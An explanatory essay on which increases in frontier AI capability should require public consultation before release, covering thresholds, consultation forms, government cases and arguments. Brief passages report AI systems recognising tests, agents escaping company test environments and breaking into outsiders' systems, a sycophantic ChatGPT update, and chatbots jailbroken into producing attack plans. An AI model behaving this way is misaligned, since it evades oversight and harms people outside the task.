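# Which increases in AI capability should require public consultation before release

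## Frontier models, capability tests and how the question arose

One proposal in AI governance would require companies to consult the public before releasing a model much more capable than earlier ones. A company would have to inform the public about the model, take responses, and give a reasoned answer to them. Supporters point to the size of the risks and to how few people make these decisions now. Opponents worry about delay, secrecy and rivalry between countries. Developers release new models all the time, and hardly anyone would want a consultation on every one, so the proposal needs a rule for which releases require one, and most of the difficulty is in writing that rule.

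### What a frontier model is

The proposal concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, answer questions and operate software, whereas a narrow one might only recommend videos.

Policy documents define the frontier in two ways. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines it by rank, as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines it by danger, as models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A rule based on rank could cover a harmless model and stop covering a dangerous one once newer models surpassed it, even though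 it was no less dangerous. The leading companies later signed a definition based on rank.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build these models in stages. They first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, a neural network (layers of simple connected units) processes billions or trillions of examples. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds until it meets their specification. Finally, they build it into a product with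 a chat window, filters against harmful requests and access to other software. By early 2026, a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

For years most gains in capability came from larger training runs. More recently they have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting a model compute for longer on each question while it writes out intermediate steps. So developers, and to some extent users, can make a model markedly better without a larger training run. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways to improve a model after release: a customer trains it further on specialist data, someone connects it to a search engine, or someone discovers that it solves more problems when asked to reason step by step.

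An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which can only describe the available flights, an agent can book one.

### How people measure capability

The cheapest capability test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. For example, leading models scored above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by late 2025. Anyone with access to a model can repeat such a test, which makes benchmarks attractive to rule-makers. But benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a collection of undergraduate-level exam questions, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. A model whose training data included the questions will also score well, whatever its ability.

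Another method is to compare the model with human experts on the same work. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score. People who have never heard of GPQA can understand such a result, which matters if the public is to respond to it. But the result applies only to the tasks compared. For example, some AI systems have diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than physicians, but this is a small part of practising medicine.

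Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help cause severe harm, for instance by finding exploitable flaws in software or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Biology tests have often been inconclusive. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

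None of these methods reliably predicts what a model will do once people are using it, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, but they can also miss dangers, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Some abilities are discovered only when very many people try the model. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people before discovering some of what it can do. This complicates public consultation before release, because nobody yet knows some of what the public would need to be told.

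### Triggers, thresholds and proxies

Suppose a town requires a public hearing before anyone puts up a building of more than 1,000 square metres. The trigger is the condition, stated in advance, that makes the hearing compulsory, in this case a planned floor area above the threshold of 1,000 square metres. Floor area is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the residents care about, such as traffic, noise and lost daylight.

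Proxies produce both false negatives and false positives. Under the town's floor-area rule, a nightclub of 900 square metres gets no hearing, while a quiet archive of 1,100 does. A builder can also avoid a hearing by putting up two blocks of 990 square metres each. The town may still prefer this rule to one about "disruptive" buildings, because anyone with the plans can check floor area, but people could argue for years about what counts as disruptive.

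Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators might begin with models trained using a very large number of arithmetic operations, known as training compute. They added that this proxy would need refining, because better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. The UK government advised developers to tie each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. It also suggested setting a lower threshold as a buffer, in case a model jumps past the level of real concern before safeguards are ready. The government acknowledged that no set of predefined tests is likely to detect every risk, and that developers may also need to weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings. Observers will disagree about how to weigh these, because doing so requires judgement.

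A developer usually sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy stating which safeguards each capability requires. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

### From democratic bounds to trusted actors

One of the early calls for a public say came from a developer, OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company had expressed the hope that the world's institutions would agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI, with individuals free to choose within them. Three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further in *Governance of superintelligence*, dated 22 May 2023. They wrote that people everywhere should "democratically decide" the limits and default settings of AI systems, and that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight. They admitted that they did not yet know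 how to design a mechanism for this.

The essay also contained something close to a trigger. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect it. The essay floated an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. But it did not connect the threshold to its passage about democracy, in which the public would settle the general bounds through a separate process.

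Three days later, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making, each with at least 500 participants. The suggested questions were about how models should behave, such as whether an assistant may give medical advice or how it should discuss public figures. OpenAI chose questions of this kind because it could change a model to fit the participants' answers and compare the versions. None of the questions was about whether to release a model at all, and the results were not binding.

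OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team in the experiments produced guidelines for AI assistants, including on the divisive subject of vaccines, that had more than 72% support among Democrats, among independents and among Republicans. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. So ordinary people can reach broad agreement on hard questions about AI, but a single round of online responses shortly before a release could misrepresent public opinion.

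The 2023 proposals for regulation involved the public earlier in the process, when general standards were being set. Anderljung and colleagues called for safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Before deployment, a developer would assess the risks and bring in outside experts, and the findings would determine whether and how it could release the model. They expected experts and interested groups to draft the standards, and called for wider societal discussion in creating them, but left the decision on a particular model to developers, outside experts and regulators. The UK government took a similar line that October. It noted that risk thresholds often concern risks that developers impose on the rest of society. It therefore suggested, as one of several optional practices, that companies might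 publish their thresholds and set them in consultation with outside stakeholders.

In May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), it announced 16 signatories, including OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, and more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own.

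In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, the companies undertook to define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. The commitments distinguish trusted actors from the public, because companies should still share with trusted actors information that is too sensitive to publish. Under the last commitment, companies explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks, so a company could meet it by stating that the public takes no part.

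A year later, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies had largely defined the thresholds themselves. They cited Google, which reported in March 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. They gave Google credit for reporting this, but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They proposed involving government, academia and civil society. That would bring in many more participants, but mainly organisations, and citizens who belong to none of them would still have no obvious way to take part.

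By November 2025, OpenAI's position had changed. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recommended minimal extra regulation for AI at about its current level of capability. For superintelligence, the company expected to work closely with the executive branches and agencies of several countries. It still put accountability to public institutions first, but the 2025 text does not mention the democratic decision-making by people around the world that OpenAI had proposed in 2023.

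In 2026 the demand came mostly from outside the companies. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to govern the speed of development. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complained that a handful of executives and officials were deciding in private, and cited a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported another survey in which half the voters thought AI was moving too fast. These figures show unease and a wish for somebody to act, but support for regulation or a pause is not quite the same as support for a consultation before each major release.

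### Models in late 2026

The models' growing capabilities had made the question more pressing. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on research and engineering work before releasing them on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices. The two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to this class of model because it considered the models so disruptive,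 then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later. A consultation on that release would have had to fit into that period. Safeguards across the industry remained imperfect. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, describes how US government investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. Kornbluh also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

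### What a rule has to specify

A rule that makes consultation compulsory has to specify what increases, by how much, before what step, and whom to consult. The town's planning rule specifies all four, requiring consultation with residents before building starts when floor area increases by 1,000 square metres. The AI proposals of 2023 and 2024 are less complete. OpenAI's leaders named a step, deployment, and a very large public, but gave no figure for the capability that would require the public's oversight. Anderljung and colleagues advised developers to avoid large jumps in capability between model generations, and left the exact scope of regulation for a wider range of people to work out. At Seoul, the companies' commitments covered both development and deployment, but the companies kept the choice of thresholds for themselves and promised to consult only actors they trusted.

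## What counts as public consultation

In a public consultation, people outside the developer and the government can influence a decision before it is made. The decision-maker must tell them what is pending, let them respond, and answer with reasons. In the town with the floor-area rule, the council publishes the building plans, hears the residents, and explains why it is approving the plans anyway or why it has changed its mind. If the council skips any of these steps, or takes them after it has decided, it has not consulted the public.

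Three other procedures are easy to confuse with public consultation. A company that publishes its test results on the day it releases a model has made a disclosure, which informs people too late for them to respond. In an official review, government scientists or their chosen partners examine the model without public involvement. Opinion polls reach a more representative group than most consultations do, but respondents learn little about the decision and nobody has to answer them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The question was worded differently in each poll, and a company could not learn from any of them whether the public wanted it to release a particular model.

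User reports come after the decision to release a model. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that would collect such reports and look for patterns. Its main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Such reports can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, but they come too late for a model with open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

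Consent and veto give the public more power than consultation does. A decision that requires consent cannot go ahead until the affected people agree, and a veto lets a person or body stop a decision. A developer with only a duty to consult could receive thousands of objections, answer them all properly and still release the model the next day.

### How much power each form gives

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods, thought that officials often used consultation to avoid sharing power. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight forms of participation by how far citizens can determine the result. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials set out to educate or "cure" the participants. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation,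 tokenism. Citizens can hear and speak, and under placation they can also advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only in the top three forms, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, where they negotiate with officials, hold most of the decision-making seats or run the programme themselves.

Arnstein called consultation on its own a "sham", because nothing assures people that officials will take their ideas into account. At a meeting in New Haven about a federal grant, officials asked a mostly hostile crowd to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, then presented this as participation in planning. Consultation went better in Denver. Planners there had assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to avoid overpriced local shops. The residents explained that these shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners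 agreed to set up credit institutions instead, although apparently nothing obliged them to listen.

A duty to give reasons provides some of the assurance that Arnstein found missing. Officials who must explain publicly why an objection fails will find it harder to ignore a good one. But they still make the decision, so even a well-run consultation ranks below partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

### The main forms, step by step

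US federal agencies mostly consult the public through notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule or a description of the issues, and cites its legal authority. Anyone interested may send in written data, views or arguments. After considering them, the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

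The act sets no minimum period for comments. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 or more for complex rules. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes that a presidential order recommends at least 60 days. The agency must respond to major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. It may not decide by counting the comments for and against. It can skip the procedure for "good cause", such as an emergency, and the act exempts military and foreign affairs functions. A government that treated frontier models as a national security matter might well rely on these exceptions.

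Inviting comments takes little work, but reading and answering them can take a great deal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page explanation. Most rules attract far less attention. Comments have some effect, especially when they contain new data, but EDGI's guide for commenters, *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, warns that a final rule is rarely drastically different from the proposal.

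An agency may also hold a public hearing during the comment period, and some statutes require one. A hearing may take only an evening and needs little more than a room, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. If the hearing is part of rule-making, the agency must answer the important points raised there, as it must for written comments. Officials who hold a meeting on their own initiative, as in New Haven, may have no duty to respond.

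The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot so that the group mirrors the population. The members hear evidence, deliberate with the help of trained facilitators and make recommendations. Enríquez and colleagues say assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. An assembly meets over an extended period and costs far more per participant than a comment period, because it has to pay for sampling, facilitators, a venue and the members' time. The members learn much more about the subject than most commenters do, but the assembly leaves out nearly everyone else affected. The members' influence depends on what the sponsor promised. If the sponsor promised only to listen, the assembly is on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

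A vote in a legislature is a decision by elected representatives, although the legislature may consult the public first. The process can take days or years. Representatives can bind a company by law, which a citizens' assembly can do only if a law gives it that power. They owe individual citizens no reasoned reply, and voters judge them at the next election. The US Congress can also review agency rules after notice and comment. The most economically significant rules normally wait at least 60 days before taking effect to allow for this review, and Congress can void a rule by passing a resolution that the President signs.

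### A rule, a class of models or a single release

A public consultation could cover a general rule, such as how much help with biological weapons is too much for any public model. It could also cover a class of models, such as those with open weights above some level of capability, or a single decision, such as whether one company should release one model next month.

Administrative law makes a similar distinction between making a rule and deciding a single permit. The town council makes a rule for all future buildings when it sets its threshold of 1,000 square metres, and applies that rule to one applicant when it decides on a particular warehouse. A rule depends largely on values and general facts and affects too many people for each to have a separate hearing, so the law lets everyone comment. A permit depends on facts about one site, and the applicant, who has the most at stake, usually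 has the strongest right to be heard. The neighbours' rights depend on the law governing that kind of permit.

A release decision looks more like a permit than a rule. The notice-and-comment section of the Administrative Procedure Act covers only rule-making, so if Congress created licences for frontier models, the public would have no right under that section to comment on individual licences unless Congress added one. Where a company alone decides on a release, no agency is involved, so a statute would have to make the company responsible for answering the public.

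It is unclear whether the public should be consulted on individual releases at all. In the forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions stayed within those limits. Xiyue considers them poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. A release involves both kinds of question. Whether a model can guide a novice towards a pathogen is a technical question, but how much of that risk to accept in exchange for better medicine is a question of values. People can discuss the question of values before any particular model exists. But they would be commenting on models they have never seen, and somebody would later have to judge whether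 a real model fits what they had in mind.

One compromise is to consult on a class of models. The public would comment once on the class and the conditions for release, and each model in the class that met the conditions could then be released. A model outside the class would require a new consultation. Caputo similarly proposes that a government agency that uses AI to apply its rules should go through a new public process if it updates the model so much that it has in effect amended a rule. Someone would still have to decide how large an update must be to count as an amendment.

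### What happened when governments asked about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three government consultations on AI. The US requested comment on a class of models, those with open weights, while Colombia and Australia asked about general policy. None of the three asked about a particular release.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open model weights | National AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
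| Comment period | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 public |
| Largest groups | Individuals 74%, firms 9% | Academia 58%, private sector 25% | Individuals 36%, firms 24% (of public responses) |
| Government's next document | Report, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 | Interim response, 17 January 2024 |

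The US consultation drew about one response per million inhabitants. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran it, asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few, and some seemed confused. A third of the individuals were anonymous, and they strongly favoured open models. Although three quarters of the comments came from individuals, Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as mostly insiders with a stake in the dispute over open and closed models. This is not very surprising, since the agency had announced the consultation through an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks.

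Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its draft roadmap. The ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The final roadmap appeared six days after the deadline. It had the same structure and content as the draft and did not identify any changes made in response to comments. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the responses carefully and incorporated relevant contributions.

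Australia made the most effort to consult the public. Besides taking written submissions, it held eleven roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 attendances in all. In its interim response, the government set out what people had said, replied to some individual submissions and promised a temporary expert group to design safeguards. The group worked until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia, because they trace its expert group to requests in the submissions. Their criticism of the United States is more serious. An official said that the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say which, and by their account its report did not show how the comments had influenced it. The comments may have had some influence, but the people who wrote them could not tell. The United States consultation,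 the only one of the three that dealt with a class of models, therefore lacked a reasoned answer to the comments.

AI companies have reached many more people. Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, lists several of their exercises. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. The following year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than the standard version. In 2025, an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude, in 159 countries, within a week. The questions were about how people used AI and what they hoped to use it for, and no pending decision depended on the answers, so this was closer to a survey than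 a consultation. It shows, though, that a company can question many people quickly. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and no public consultation.

### The proposal for a global assembly

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed an independent citizens' assembly that would represent the whole world. They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag, which feeds them all for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only when he no longer trusts the others to stay. Landemore and Tang argue that the competitors would likewise all be better off with a shared slowdown, but each is afraid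 that the others will race ahead.

On this view, the competitors need reassurance more than they need a world regulator. Somebody must verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and someone all sides trust must vouch for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But the companies appoint these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang want their assembly to do the vouching.

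The stag-hunt argument works only if both governments prefer cooperating to racing. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that at least one of them may prefer the race. Even a successful assembly would deal with the general pace of development and leave decisions about individual releases to others. It would also be slow to organise. For a related plan, a worldwide constitution for AI, Landemore suggests starting with a consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft within months. People would then deliberate online, and local, national and global assemblies would follow as time allowed. The constitution would bind governments through reputation, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, with no court to enforce it.

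### Organised interests and machine-written comments

A common objection is that organised interests capture comment processes. The three government consultations give this some support, since respondents were mostly people already following the subject. The opposite worry is that anyone with a chatbot can now flood an agency with comments. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) reports that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures. Enríquez and colleagues note that even before that, agencies struggled to find the useful points among masses of duplicate comments.

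Flooding does less damage to notice and comment than it would to a vote. Agencies are not allowed to decide by counting comments, so ten thousand copies of one argument should carry no more weight than one copy. The copies still take time to process, but software can group duplicates, and Caputo expects AI to help agencies with this work. A flood of distinct arguments with invented evidence would be harder to handle because staff would have to check each one.

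Capture is the harder problem, and the rule against counting comments makes it worse. If only arguments and data matter, whoever can pay for lawyers and studies has the advantage. According to EDGI, an agency can answer a comment that offers no evidence or reasoning by just saying that it disagrees. In a consultation on a frontier model, the developer would have by far the most data. A citizens' assembly is harder to capture this way because the organisers choose its members by lot, although they also choose the experts who speak to it. An agency could ask an assembly how much risk is acceptable and use written comments to gather evidence.

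### AI-assisted and simulated participation

AI could also make it cheaper to consult many people properly. Enríquez and colleagues argue that models can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions, at little extra cost per participant. They want people to keep making the judgements themselves, and they warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes an experiment in Seoul that took roughly this approach. An assembly of fifty randomly chosen residents discussed climate policy while other citizens sent in opinions online. AI helped those citizens express their views, sorted the submissions to show which views were widely shared, and summarised them for the assembly.

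In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked 746 Americans to divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants debated directly with four AI agents, were interviewed by an agent that then debated on their behalf, or were interviewed by a single model that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for debating directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model. On longer questionnaires, being represented by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap and 82% of the fairness gap between the single model and direct debate. Nobody debated with other humans, so the experiment could not compare agents with an ordinary assembly.

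The agents were also easy to exploit. In 5,947 further debates between agents representing invented people, the agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the result towards their own side. Four in five human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

Simulated respondents, whose opinions are generated by a model, do not count as public consultation. No member of the public has learned of the decision or responded to it, and there is nobody to reply to. A simulation can at best predict what people would say, and it is doubtful that current models do this well. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey. It found that the models' answers often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent's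 and covered a narrower range of opinion than people's answers do. Simulations can still be useful for testing a questionnaire before real people see it.

An agent that speaks for a real person, much as a lawyer does, comes closer to counting as consultation. It could be part of a consultation if the person knew what was being decided, could correct the agent and received the reasoned answer. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss confidential information that companies cannot share with the public, which would be useful when the model is unreleased. But if the decision depended on test results that only the agents had seen, the people they represented could not judge whether the answer was sound.

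## The argument for consulting the public, premise by premise

A company could know exactly how to consult the public and still see no reason to do it. The case for making it consult has five premises:

1. Some releases impose serious risks on people who have not agreed to them.
2. How much risk to accept for what benefit is a value judgement, which expertise alone cannot settle.
3. People who face such risks have a claim to a say.
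4. Markets, elections, company boards and official review do not give them one.
5. Consultation gives them one at a tolerable cost.

Suppose someone wants to store fireworks in a warehouse beside a row of houses. The neighbours would share the danger but not the profits. An engineer can estimate the chance of an explosion, but no calculation can settle whether the new jobs are worth the risk. The neighbours can't escape the danger by refusing to buy fireworks. The next council election is three years away, and a public hearing would take one evening. Most people would probably want the hearing. Critics dispute each point of comparison between the warehouse and a frontier model.

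### Risks to people who have not agreed

A chatbot's users accept its terms, but it can also harm others who never agreed to them, such as a hospital whose records a criminal steals with the chatbot's help. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Hendrix reports that agents run by Anthropic and Meta have also broken into outsiders' systems.

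One objection is that people impose risks on each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians without consulting them before each journey. The premise therefore covers only serious risks, although someone still has to decide which risks are serious.

Another objection is that a release may add very little risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a new one protects nobody. This is often true, and it limits the argument to releases that give people dangerous abilities they could not get before. A further difficulty is that harm does not always start with a release. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of the companies' own test environments. These incidents show that frontier models can harm outsiders, but a consultation before release might have come too late.

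### Values and expertise

Suppose testers estimate that releasing a model would add a one in 10,000 chance per year of a deadly epidemic and also speed up medical research. No experiment can show whether the faster research justifies the added risk. Values also affect the testing, because someone must decide how sure the testers must be before a release. The developers who released models in 2025 after inconclusive biology tests accepted some doubt, and a more cautious person might have waited. Publix, a German journalism organisation, urges journalists and activists to resist when companies present such decisions as purely technical.

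Critics reply that the public judges badly when it does not understand the facts. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI, and warns that wide participation is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own. Participants might spend all their time on killer robots, for example, and never discuss software flaws in hospitals. This is a good reason to give participants evidence and time, as citizens' assemblies do, but a weaker reason to leave the value judgement to experts, who know more about the risks but have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should bear.

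Americans trust independent experts from outside government and the industry most to regulate AI, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This counts somewhat against public consultation, though people can want independent experts to regulate AI and still want a say in the rules.

Another worry is that the public's values may be oppressive. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises an idea of democracy in which the majority discovers the correct values and pressures minorities to accept them. A consultation on AI carries less of this danger than a binding vote would, because the decision-maker has to answer a good argument even if only one person makes it.

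### Who has a claim to a say

The idea that people should have a say in what affects them goes back to a Latin maxim that what touches all needs the approval of all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the idea appeals because people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. A democracy is usually thought to answer to the citizens of its own territory. As the political theorists Fung and Gray point out, this leaves outsiders with no democratic way to protect their interests, however deeply a decision affects them. AI can easily affect outsiders. For example, a company in San Francisco can release a model that a criminal in a second country uses against a hospital in a third.

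The principle is hard to apply because a decision affects different people depending on its outcome. Suppose a council must choose a site for a rubbish dump. Only people near the chosen site will smell it, but nobody knows who they are until the council has chosen, so everyone near any possible site needs a say. Drawing up the list of possible sites was also a decision, and it affected even more people. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), concluded from this reasoning that, in principle, virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything.

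Some critics accept the logic but point out that such a principle can no longer settle who should take part in which decision, which was its original purpose. Others doubt that people with very different stakes should have an equal say. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare several ways of weighting votes. One gives people more weight on a decision the more it affects them. Another gives everyone the same total voting power, which they can divide among decisions as they like.

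Consultation on frontier models avoids much of this trouble. A powerful model could affect almost anyone, so Goodin's conclusion is less absurd here than for a rubbish dump. Because a consultation is not a vote, it needs no electoral roll or vote weighting, but it also gives people less than the principle seems to entitle them to.

Himmelreich denies that democratic legitimacy is required here. One defense of this view is that a state needs authority from its citizens because it forces them to obey, whereas a company that releases a chatbot forces nobody to do anything. But people don't choose to be the target of a cyberattack, and a company that exposes them to a serious risk like this takes away some of their choice, even though it gives no orders.

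Compensation is a more practical alternative. The law lets people do many risky things without asking anyone, as long as they pay for any damage. This works well for dented cars but badly when the victims are dead, when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets. People have the strongest claim to be consulted beforehand when money cannot repair the harm.

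### Whether people already have a say

Markets give a say to customers, who can cancel their subscriptions. They give none to people harmed by a model they have never used.

Elections are a much better alternative because they give everyone a vote on who makes the law. Himmelreich considers wider participation redundant with existing governance. If voters do not elect candidates who promise to slow AI down, they may care more about other issues. In the survey Gold reported, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues.

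Supporters of consultation reply that people cast one vote on dozens of issues at once, so a candidate can ignore what most of them want on AI. Spending by organised interests makes this easier. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, gives the example of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI safety law and then ran for Congress. A political fund financed partly by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against Bores, who lost. Gioino compares AI with gun control, where close to 90% of Americans in both parties support background checks but Congress rarely acts.

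This evidence is mixed. A group that received $20 million from Anthropic spent money to support Bores, candidates lose primaries for many reasons, and New York did pass the law. If Congress cannot regulate AI, it cannot create a duty to consult the public either. But it would have to create that duty only once, and people would then have a say on each qualifying release without waiting for an election. People in other countries whom an American model might harm could also comment, although no American election represents them.

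Company boards answer mainly to shareholders, and few people trust companies to look after everyone else. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In the autumn of 2026, the issue became a dispute about who should set the pace of AI development. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. "Society must have a say in how this technology is used", he wrote, and a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

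Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not regulate itself. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can fine the banks. Evaluators invited by Anthropic have no such power behind them. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If Anthropic's investors pay them properly, they are hardly independent. Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, who did call on governments to make other companies accept evaluators. But Anthropic made its own commitment voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

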